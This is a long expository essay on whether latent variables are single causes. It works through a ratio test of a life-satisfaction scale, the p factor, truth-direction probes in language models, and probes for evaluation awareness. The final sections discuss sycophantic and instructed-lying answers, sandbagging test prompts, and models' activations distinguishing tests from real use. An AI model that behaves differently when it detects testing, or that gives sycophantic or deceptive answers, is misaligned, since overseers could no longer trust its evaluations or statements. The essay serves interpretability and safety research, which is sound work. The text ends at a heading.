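The comparison of leavers and stayers passes the test, but the bonus fails it, perhaps because the bonus raised general satisfaction by 0.2 and also directly raised the answer about pay. An employer who looked only at the average of the three items would see an improvement of 0.28 without knowing that most of it came from one question.

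Interventions of this kind can also change how well the basic model fits. If a new benefit directly affects two items on a longer questionnaire, those two will become more closely correlated as more people receive the benefit, and one factor may no longer be enough to account for the correlations.

### Why confounding does not invalidate the test

An unmeasured confounder could have distorted the estimated effect of poverty in Slovenia, but the ratio test does not have this weakness. Suppose that illness makes people less satisfied and also kills some of them, while satisfaction itself has no effect on survival. People who die will then have been less satisfied than survivors, say by 0.5 on the scale of η. In a structural model, each item still reflects that gap in proportion to its loading, so the ratios agree.

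Illness could upset the ratios only if it affected some item by a route other than η. For example, it might lower people's opinion of their present conditions but not of their past decisions. The structural model rules out such effects, so a failed test would still count against the model. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that Z need not be a cause or an effect of η. For the same reason, the test cannot establish whether satisfaction prolongs life.

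### Five statements and four years of deaths

The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. People rate each of its statements from 1 to 7, and researchers add up the ratings. By 2022, publications had cited the scale more than 34,000 times.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. Kim and colleagues had already followed 12,998 of its participants for four years after they completed the scale in 2010 or 2012. The most satisfied third were 26% less likely to die than the least satisfied third, after adjustment for wealth, illness, smoking, depressive symptoms, personality and much else. Kim and colleagues also examined each statement separately. A risk ratio below 1 means that people who agreed more strongly were less likely to die:

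| Statement, in brief | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Life is nearly ideal in most respects | 0.75 | 0.61–0.91 |
| Conditions of life are excellent | 0.79 | 0.66–0.95 |
| Satisfied with life | 0.72 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Has obtained the most important things so far | 0.85 | 0.73–0.99 |
| Would change almost nothing if life began again | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |

The fifth statement stands out, but this table does not yet provide a ratio test, because an item with a low loading should have a weaker association with death even if the structural model is true.

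The formal test takes the loadings into account. For the 12,135 people with complete records, the test statistic was 57.25. If the structural model were true, the statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of items), which has a mean of 4. The chance of a value at least as high as 57.25 would then be about 1 in 90 billion.

This version estimates the loadings from the correlations between items and assumes that the e_i are independent. Two similarly worded statements could violate that assumption and cause a false rejection. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore devised a second version that needs no loadings but requires at least three groups of people. In a structural model, the item differences between groups 1 and 2 must be proportional to those between groups 1 and 3. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt formed four groups according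 to whether people died and whether they had exercised at least once a week some years earlier. The statistic for 10,362 people was 141.73, compared with the 8 expected under a structural model.

The second result is strong evidence against the structural model, but it is less clearly evidence about mortality, because the items may have differed in their relation to exercise. Neither statistic measures how much the ratios differed, and with over 10,000 people even a modest discrepancy can produce a tiny probability. The risk ratios suggest the discrepancy was not trivial, because agreement with the fifth statement had almost no association with survival.

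### What could explain the rejection

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude that the scale does not measure a single underlying satisfaction with uniform effects on outcomes. Rejecting the one-factor reading does not establish which alternative is correct. The circumstances and attitudes that the items describe might each affect survival directly. There might be several latent variables, such as contentment with the present and absence of regret, or a combination of latent variables and direct effects.

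Researchers can test some of these alternatives. In the preprint of their paper, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) extend the theorem to several latent variables. With two latent variables, the five item differences for any outside variable must be a combination of the same two patterns of loadings, which still leaves three constraints to test against the data.

A simpler response would be to drop the statement about reliving one's life. The other four statements might then pass the test for mortality, but they could still fail it for another outcome or for a treatment. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt regard whether absence of regret belongs to life satisfaction as a conceptual question, and they don't think anyone should abandon the scale. It can still be a useful summary of how people judge their lives.

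The life satisfaction score can even serve as an exposure if researchers accept a looser causal interpretation. VanderWeele (2020), in *Causal inference and constructed measures*, proposes one that does not require a single latent variable. Under it, comparing people who score 30 with people who score 15 corresponds to an imaginary trial. Each participant in one arm would receive a combination of circumstances and attitudes drawn at random from similar people who score 30, and each participant in the other arm would receive one drawn from similar people who score 15. This resembles averaging over the different ways of reaching a given total cholesterol. Nobody could run such a trial, and its result would not show which part of a person's life to improve.

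### Items that miss part of the range

There could also be a single latent variable despite the rejection. The theorem's proof assumes that the average answer rises linearly with η, but answers on a seven-point scale have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that most deaths occur among very dissatisfied people, and that one item mainly separates the fairly satisfied from the very satisfied. Answers to that item will differ little between the people who died and those who survived, even if the item reflects the same η as the others. The statement about changing almost nothing might be such an item, since only very contented people may agree with it. Both versions of the test assume linearity, so neither can exclude this explanation.

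VanderWeele gives an example of such distortion in his lecture slides, *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*. He simulated 1,000 people's answers to six items that all depended equally strongly on one variable. Three items could not register values much below average, and the other three could not register values much above it. A one-factor model fitted terribly, while a two-factor model fitted well. Real questionnaires about optimism may have the same problem. If someone strongly disagrees that things never go her way, her answer shows that she is not a pessimist, but not whether she is a great optimist. Researchers who factor-analyze one such questionnaire consistently find two factors, and some interpret them as independent traits of optimism and pessimism.

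Curved relationships can also make tests fail Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which requires certain products of correlations between pairs of tests to match. Suppose four tests reflect one normally distributed variable U with variance 1. If two of them depend on U + U² and the other two on U alone, the first pair has a covariance of 3 and every other pair has a covariance of 1. The products that should match are then 3 × 1 and 1 × 1, even though the tests have only one common cause.

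Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, designed a test that allows for such curves. It transforms two of the four items so that they depend on U in the same way as a third, then checks whether all three have the same relation to the fourth. They applied it to four tests of spatial ability and to survey questions about four kinds of dishonest behaviour, and both data sets were consistent with a single common factor. A similar correction to the ratio test could show whether the life satisfaction result depends on assuming linear relations. Ying and colleagues tested only relations among the items, so the single factor in each data set might still fail to explain how the items relate to an outside variable.

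### What a pass would not prove

An outside variable that is unrelated to all the items passes automatically, because every difference is zero. A small study may also pass because it can't detect unequal ratios. Even in a large study, a pass applies only to the outcome or treatment tested, as the bonus example shows. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would accept a structural model as a reasonable approximation only after it had passed tests with many outcomes and many treatments.

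Even then, the one variable need not be a single mechanism. Thomson's many independent bonds would also pass this check for any outcome that depended equally on all of them, because each test would be related to the total of the bonds in proportion to its loading. Only an outcome or treatment that involved some bonds more than others could distinguish them from a single mechanism.

Until such evidence exists, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend examining items one at a time, though reviewers often criticise researchers for doing so. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) considers how antidepressants may affect some symptoms more than others. It notes that separate analyses are hard to interpret and that, when many symptoms are tested, some will appear to respond by chance (the multiple-comparisons problem).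 It favours models that estimate an effect on the latent variable directly.

Those models can go wrong in other ways. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated a treatment that raised a latent outcome by 2 on average. One such model estimated this effect correctly when everyone gained equally, but was substantially biased when the gains varied a little from person to person. The ratio test tolerates this variation because it compares only group averages.

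### Two variables that come to look like one

The basic model may also fit well because one latent variable affects another. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, show that data from a survey at a single time may then not be enough to distinguish one latent variable from two that are causally related.

Suppose that anxiety and depression start out independent and equally variable in a group of young people, and that each then affects the other:

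anxiety next year = 0.8 × anxiety + 0.2 × depression

depression next year = 0.8 × depression + 0.2 × anxiety

Each person's anxiety and depression add up to a constant, while the difference between them shrinks by 40% a year. The correlation between anxiety and depression is 0.47 after one year, 0.77 after two, 0.91 after three and 0.99 after five. Researchers who surveyed these people in the fifth year would find a single factor behind questions about both.

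Anxiety and depression would still be two variables. If a therapy lowered anxiety by 1 unit and had no direct effect on depression, the items would fail a ratio test right after treatment. Five years later, anxiety would be 0.54 lower and depression 0.46 lower, so the items might well pass. Researchers who want to detect separate variables should therefore measure both soon after the treatment.

VanderWeele and Batty prove a general version. In a system like this, each pattern of differences between people either persists or fades. With two variables, both patterns can persist only if neither variable affects the other. Otherwise, at most one persists, and a single factor is enough to describe it. The same holds for larger sets of variables if each one increases all the others.

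The proof assumes that new shocks die away. VanderWeele and Batty think this may be a reasonable approximation after middle age, when education, wealth and long-term levels of distress tend to change less, but they acknowledge that it will not always be realistic. If instead equally large, independent shocks hit anxiety and depression every year, and the 0.8 in the example were 0.7, the correlation between anxiety and depression would settle at about 0.6. A large survey could then reveal two factors, but because of rotation it could not show whether they were correlated factors with separate items or independent factors that both affect every item.

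The result is relevant to a dispute over whether questionnaires on anxiety and depression measure one thing or two. In 1993, Feldman concluded from factor analyses that they may measure general negative mood. Norton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale in 2013, using 28 samples. But many long-term studies have found that anxiety makes later depression more likely, and that depression makes later anxiety more likely. VanderWeele and Batty argue that one would then expect a single factor even if the two conditions are distinct. They recommend collecting data at two or more times, but say the method for analysing such data still needs work.

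### Replies from psychometrics

No psychometrician seems to have published a direct reply to the ratio test, but several had already separated the statistical model from its causal interpretation. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla reserve the term "reflective model" for the causal interpretation. In *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can*, Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) complain that psychologists adopt reflective models without considering whether the construct causes the answers.

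Latent variables can also be defended as useful even if they are not causes. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* describes them as technical tools for putting different tests on a common scale and for adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on earlier answers. This is a good defence of the basic model, and the ratio test does not undermine it. But it does not support the claim that raising life satisfaction would reduce mortality, which is causal.

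### The general factor of psychopathology

People with one mental disorder are more likely to have others or to develop them later. In *The p factor*, Caspi, Houts and colleagues analysed this overlap in a long-running study of people from Dunedin, New Zealand, and asked whether there is one general factor behind psychiatric disorders. Researchers call this factor *p*, by analogy with *g*, and some believe it reflects a single cause of all symptoms of mental illness.

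Nobody seems to have published a ratio test of p, though one would be easy to specify. It would check whether childhood abuse, for example, is related to the symptoms of each disorder in proportion to that disorder's loading on p. Most of the debate has been about how well different models fit. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* compares four models of 12 sets of symptoms, including those of alcohol dependence, depression and psychosis. One has only p, one has three correlated factors, one places p above those three factors, and one is a *bifactor* model, in which each symptom reflects both p and a narrower factor unrelated to p. It also checks whether p is related to risk factors in similar ways across models. That can show that p is robust to the choice of model, but a ratio test would have to compare the disorders with one another.

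Good fit is particularly weak evidence with bifactor models. *On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* explains that adding a general factor to any model with several correlated factors almost always improves the fit, partly by hiding small errors elsewhere in the model. The resulting factor is often ambiguous and may mean different things in different studies. The paper recommends leaving out one of the narrower factors, so that the general factor takes its meaning from the symptoms the omitted factor would have covered, but researchers then have to choose in advance which factor to omit.

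*Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* gives an example of this ambiguity. Items from every questionnaire loaded fairly highly on its general factor, but those about intrusive thoughts and depression loaded highest. The factor might therefore represent something those problems share rather than something common to all mental illness.

Aristodemou and colleagues (2023) compared the common-cause theory with mutualism, in which different kinds of symptoms make one another worse. They followed 1,482 people from early to late adolescence, and mutualism fitted the changes in p better. But mutualism also predicted mostly positive influences between different kinds of symptoms, and they were not mostly positive. This also makes it harder to explain p using VanderWeele and Batty's proof, which for more than two variables guarantees a single factor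 only when every influence is positive.

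## Is there one truth direction in a language model?

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it processes a sentence. Many have searched those numbers for a *truth direction*, an axis along which true statements score higher than false ones. Such an axis could help people catch cases where a model gives a false answer despite having the information to answer correctly.

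A probe that separates true from false statements in one collection supports only a summary claim. Calling its direction *the* truth direction is a common-cause claim. It means that the network computes a single quantity that depends on whether a statement is true, whatever the topic or wording, and that this quantity produces the separation in every collection. The intervention claim is that raising a statement's probe score makes the network treat the statement as true, no matter which change to the activations raises the score.

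### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements simple enough for a language model to identify correctly as true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". The model processes each statement separately, and Marks and Tegmark record its activation at the end of the statement. Information in language models flows only forwards, so the activation at the first word cannot reflect later words (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*).

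Marks and Tegmark checked the position by running a network on a prompt that ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, and again with Chicago in place of Toronto. During the second run, they replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the first. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the network more likely to label the false statement TRUE.

The simplest truth probe is a difference of averages, like the praise direction found from customer reviews. Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts the probe's weights until its scores predict the labels as well as possible. Researchers then test the probe on statements that differ in topic or grammar from the ones used to fit it.

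### Searching without labels

Labels are a problem if people want to question a model about things they don't know themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, writes each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

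[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part penalises uncertainty, so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a total of 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a network other than truth would meet these requirements.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet these conditions. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its total loss is zero, the best possible, though the number of letters has nothing to do with whether cats are mammals.

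The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the random word perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. (In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated herself several times.)

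Principal component analysis of the differences between paired activations gave predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search. The consistency requirement therefore seems to contribute little, and both methods mostly find whatever varies most, as the first component does in the maps of European genes.

### The word "not"

Labels rule out a random word, but they leave in anything that correlates with truth in the training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann showed how much this matters by rebuilding a set of labelled probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed. They took activations from three layers of a 33-billion-parameter model and tested the probes on topics left out of training:

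| Test statements | Accuracy on plain statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Negated statements, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The wider training included the plain versions of the test statements and negated statements on the other topic. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data. About half of the negated statements were true, so 37% accuracy is worse than guessing, and the probe had picked up something relevant but with the wrong sign.

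Marks and Tegmark suggested *close association* as a possible feature of this kind. The association between "Paris" and "France" is a sign of truth in "Paris is in France" but of falsehood in "Paris is not in France". The probability of the text behaves similarly. In their largest model, its correlation with truth was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe they trained to tell likely from unlikely text was good at telling true statements from false ones where likely statements were true, but did worse than chance on some collections where likely statements tended to be false.

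Training on statements and their negations largely cancels such features, just as balancing the reviews removed the restaurant topic from the praise direction. This training also improved transfer to other collections. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. City–country associations cannot explain that result. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements are uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

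### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general* direction t_G always points from false to true. The *polarity-sensitive* direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Multiplying the signs shows what t_P responds to:

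| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product is +1 whenever the sentence pairs the city with its own country, so t_P behaves like a measure of close association. It does not detect whether a sentence contains "not". A direction that detected only "not" would shift every negated statement by the same amount and could not change their order.

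In layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, t_G separated true from false in a mix of plain and negated statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier based on it was about 94% accurate on topics left out of training. Two principal components captured more than 60% of the variance related to truth. Adding German translations or statements containing "and" or "or" did not produce a clear third component. But the first two accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

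As in factor analysis, the fit cannot determine which pair of directions the network uses. With a general direction t_G and an association direction t_P, the formula places plain statements along t_G + t_P and negated statements along t_G − t_P. It would fit exactly as well if the network instead had one truth direction for plain statements and another for negated ones. Stronger evidence for a general direction is that a probe trained on plain and negated statements separated true from false statements containing "and" or "or" better than one trained on plain statements alone.

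Bürger and colleagues also found that the two directions miss some of the difference between true and false statements. After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still tell true statements about cities from false ones, but it did not work on other topics.

### From reversal to recovery

The two directions also predict when a probe will get negated statements backwards. If a probe subtracts the averages for plain statements, its direction is t_G + t_P, apart from a constant factor. Relative to the average for its group, a true statement then scores

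plain: (t_G + t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = |t_G + t_P|²

negated: (t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

and a false statement scores the same with the opposite sign. The result for negated statements depends only on which direction is longer. With the two at right angles, for example:

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Score of true plain statement | Score of true negated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
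| 1 | 2 | +5 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | +8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +5 | +3 |

The probe in the first row ranks every false negated statement above every true one, although it works perfectly on plain statements. A researcher who tested the three probes only on plain statements would find them equally good.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this sequence inside a single network. At each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained logistic probes on 1,116 plain statements about cities, then tested them on other plain statements and on negated ones. The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

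Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explained. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.10 for t_G. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G had the larger share. These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths, so the formula predicts reversal at layer 7, no separation near layer 12 and recovery after that. If the noise level gave an AUROC of 0.999 on plain statements at layer 7, the shares there would imply about 0.04 on negated ones. The match is approximate because logistic regression fits its weights differently.

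Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in another Llama model. The directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for plain and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and eventually aligned. The formula gives right angles when t_G and t_P are equally long. A plausible explanation is that the network first retrieves whether the city and the country belong together, and takes "not" into account a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture at layer 12 as a transitional stage.

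### Counting, arithmetic and prompts

The recovered probe has limits even in later layers. At layer 25, it worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but not on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the network's activations contained some information about truth that the two-city probe missed. Most of the difficulty appeared when the list grew from two cities to three, perhaps because two cities can be checked individually without counting.

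Subject matter did not predict transfer either. A probe trained on sums with one operation averaged 0.96 on the simple statements about cities, but did much worse on sums with two operations. This is weaker evidence for separate truth directions, because the network may not have computed the answers to the harder sums. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the network's own answers, and their harder statements were also longer.

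The direction also depends on the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the direction for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the original. Without the word "Answer", the direction hardly changed. The activations at the end of a statement and just before an answer may therefore encode different information, even when the statement is the same.

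Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report better transfer in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They tested probes on logical variations of simple statements and on question answering, and found a high degree of generalisation. According to Poulis and colleagues, transfer was strong for the logical variations and weaker for harder sets of questions.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that a network can have truth directions of every degree of generality at once. They compared five kinds of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

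- definitional: a triangle has three sides
- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical: whether an action such as telling a jury the truth is wrong

The researchers added two kinds of dishonest answer. In the *sycophantic* set, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the *expectation-inverted* set, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so they counted true ones as lies.

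Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of statement, and the probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked well on one another's statements. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted answers. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, as one might expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

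Ying and colleagues take the joint probe as evidence that general directions exist even when a probe trained on one kind of statement fails to find them. They are right that a probe's failure to transfer cannot rule out a shared direction. The probe trained on plain statements about cities was reversed at layer 7, even though a general component was already present.

The joint probe is weaker evidence of a single mechanism, though. Suppose a network represents the truth of medical statements along a direction *a* and the truth of legal statements along a direction *b*, at right angles to *a*. A probe trained only on medical statements would fail on legal ones. Yet a probe trained on both would find *a* + *b*, which separates true from false in each subject. It would look like a general truth direction, although it is the sum of two unrelated ones.

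Testing on a third subject would reveal the difference. If the network represents truth about sport along another direction at right angles to both *a* and *b*, then *a* + *b* does no better than guessing on statements about sport. Researchers who want evidence of a shared direction should therefore leave a whole kind of statement out of training. Before its test on sycophantic and expectation-inverted answers, the joint probe had already trained on other examples of each. It also had to score true statements high after an ordinary prompt and low after an instruction to be dishonest, so it cannot represent literal truth alone.

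Transfer between separately trained probes, as among the five ordinary kinds of truth, is better evidence that the kinds share something, because it shows that the direction learned from one kind overlaps with the difference between true and false in the other. The overlap could still come from a common correlate, such as how familiar a claim is, or from several shared features. For example, transfer from cities to companies disappeared once the statements contained "not".

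### Angles between probes

Truth probes can point in nearly perpendicular directions and still work on each other's tasks. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity between probes was close to zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes, which transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. Some researchers have concluded from such angles that truth is different in every task, but the angles can be misleading because, in a space with 8,192 dimensions, two probes can differ along thousands of axes on which the activations hardly vary.

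They therefore used a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more:

w_A′Σw_B / √(w_A′Σw_A × w_B′Σw_B)

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Across pairs of data sets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The expression is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. Since each probe is nearly perfect on its own kind of statement, another probe whose scores closely agree with it must also do well there. The measure describes the overlap accurately but does not explain why it exists.

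The overlap also depends on the model's training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which haven't had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The other Llama models showed the same pattern, but the Qwen models showed it only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

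### Removing the shared directions

To find directions that work for only one kind of truth, Ying and colleagues removed the shared ones in stages:

1. They trained a probe on all the kinds together and subtracted each activation's component along the probe's direction.
2. They trained another probe on what remained, subtracted its direction too, and repeated the process.
3. They did the same for smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
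4. They trained probes on each kind separately, using what was left.

The first shared direction had an accuracy of 85% on logical statements and 100% on a test about insider trading, with the other sets in between. After all the removals, a probe for one kind was still accurate on that kind and mostly close to chance on the others. (The paper's main text and figure captions give different numbers of removed directions.)

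The method partly caused the failure to transfer, because the earlier stages removed whatever the different kinds of statement had in common. The high accuracy that remained is more informative, because if the network had a single truth direction, those stages would have removed it and left nothing to detect. But some of what remained may have little to do with truth. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this could have introduced subtle cues. A cue specific to the false statements about fiction would look exactly like a direction for fictional truth.

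They also used a technique called LEACE to erase the information that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth. Probes for that kind then did no better than chance, while new probes for the other kinds were still nearly perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on. If all the kinds had shared one direction, erasing it for one would have erased it for the rest. The new probes still transferred to some kinds but failed completely on others, so some directions seem to be shared by only a few kinds of truth.

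### Does the network use these directions?

A probe can read information that has no effect on what the network writes. To test for an effect, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations for false Spanish translations, and subtracted it for true ones. They measured the effect on a scale from 0, for no change, to 1, where the network labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. These are results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

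| Direction added or subtracted | False treated as true | True treated as false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, cities with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first row is strong evidence that the network uses something along that direction, particularly because the probe was not trained on any Spanish. But the first two probes had very different effects, even though they classified the translations about equally well. The effect of raising a statement's "truth" score by a comparable amount therefore depended on how it was raised, which counts against the intervention claim for the score itself.

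The third direction did not come from true and false statements, and its probe classified truth poorly on most collections. It may have worked here because likely translations are nearly always true, with a correlation of 0.95 between likelihood and truth. Successful steering on a single collection, like successful classification, therefore cannot show that a direction represents truth.

Ying and colleagues ran their own causal test on an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of correct to wrong probability by about 5% on average, mainly by making the wrong answers less likely, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. All the effects were larger on questions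 where the model already gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

These effects are too small to show that the network relies on either kind of direction, and steering rarely changed which answer the model favoured. The test also suited the specific directions, since most of them came from factual statements, while the general one had to cover sycophancy as well. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only those specific parts affect the output. In that case, the general direction could help people detect false statements but would not work well for making a model more truthful.

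## Probes for deception and for being tested

It is easy to check whether a statement about Denver is true, but safety researchers also probe for two properties that are harder to label. One is *evaluation awareness*, which means that a network's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters because safety testing assumes that a model will behave the same way once people are using it. The other is deception. A probe for either property can respond to several things at once. Tests usually look different from ordinary requests, so a probe for evaluation awareness may pick up their appearance. Deception includes white lies, bluffs, concealment and much else, so a deception probe may respond to some kinds and miss others even when its training examples are well matched.

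### A probe for being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built probes from six sets of examples at each of the model's 80 layers. The probe they chose came from short questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, each followed by "Yes" or "No". Its direction was the difference between the average activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they measured each token's position along this direction and averaged over the prompt.

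Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which mixes prompts from tests with prompts from ordinary use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations.

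The comparisons don't establish that much. A probe trained only on the difference between "Yes" and "No" answers reached 0.682, so its margin over guessing was more than half the chosen probe's. Layout also involves more than length and special characters. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts classified as tests often had more structured formatting, and that users' maths questions scored as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems.

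They then applied the probe to prompts from four tests for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those about *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), 81% of those involving role-play and 37% of the short fictional scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues worry that such tests look artificial to models. They may be right, but a probe that responded only to layout could produce the same percentages.

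### Crossing purpose with format

Benchmark questions usually follow a fixed template, such as multiple choice, while people write to a chatbot however they like. Let c be +1 for a test and −1 for real use, and let f be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for free-form text. Suppose that a probe's average score is

score = a·c + b·f

where a is the weight on purpose and b the weight on format. The four combinations then score as follows:

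| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | a + b | b − a |
| Free-form text | a − b | −a − b |

The usual training data fill only the top left and bottom right cells. Those cells determine only the sum a + b, so a probe that follows purpose and one that follows format look equally good. They differ on the other two cells. If b is larger than a, the probe gets both of those cells wrong, just as some truth probes got negated statements backwards.

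Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled all four cells and trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests in benchmark format were questions from exam-style benchmarks, and the free-form tests were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning. The free-form real use consisted of users' opening messages to ChatGPT. For real use in benchmark format, another language model rewrote users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the users' messages.

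The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests. The standard probe was trained on the usual two cells, and the paired probe on all four.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaging over the cells separates the effect of format from the effect of purpose. For the standard probe, switching from free-form text to benchmark format raises the share classified as tests by 97 percentage points, while switching from real use to a test raises it by 2. For the paired probe, the change in format raises the share by 3 points and the change in purpose raises it by 96.

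When users' messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone but kept free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it was not responding to formality. Some multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included an answer. Removing those answers raised the share classified as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had reduced the measured effect of format.

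The paired probe's success is harder to interpret than the standard probe's clear failure. Devbunova tested the paired probe on new prompts from the same four collections, and both real-use collections came from the same ChatGPT conversations. A probe that detected what people typically ask ChatGPT about would do well without representing purpose. The free-form tests are also only a stand-in, as Devbunova acknowledges, because the opening line of a dialogue need not contain anything that makes it a test. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests, although all of them are. A better check would leave whole collections out of training, as with the kinds of truth.

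### What models report about the same prompts

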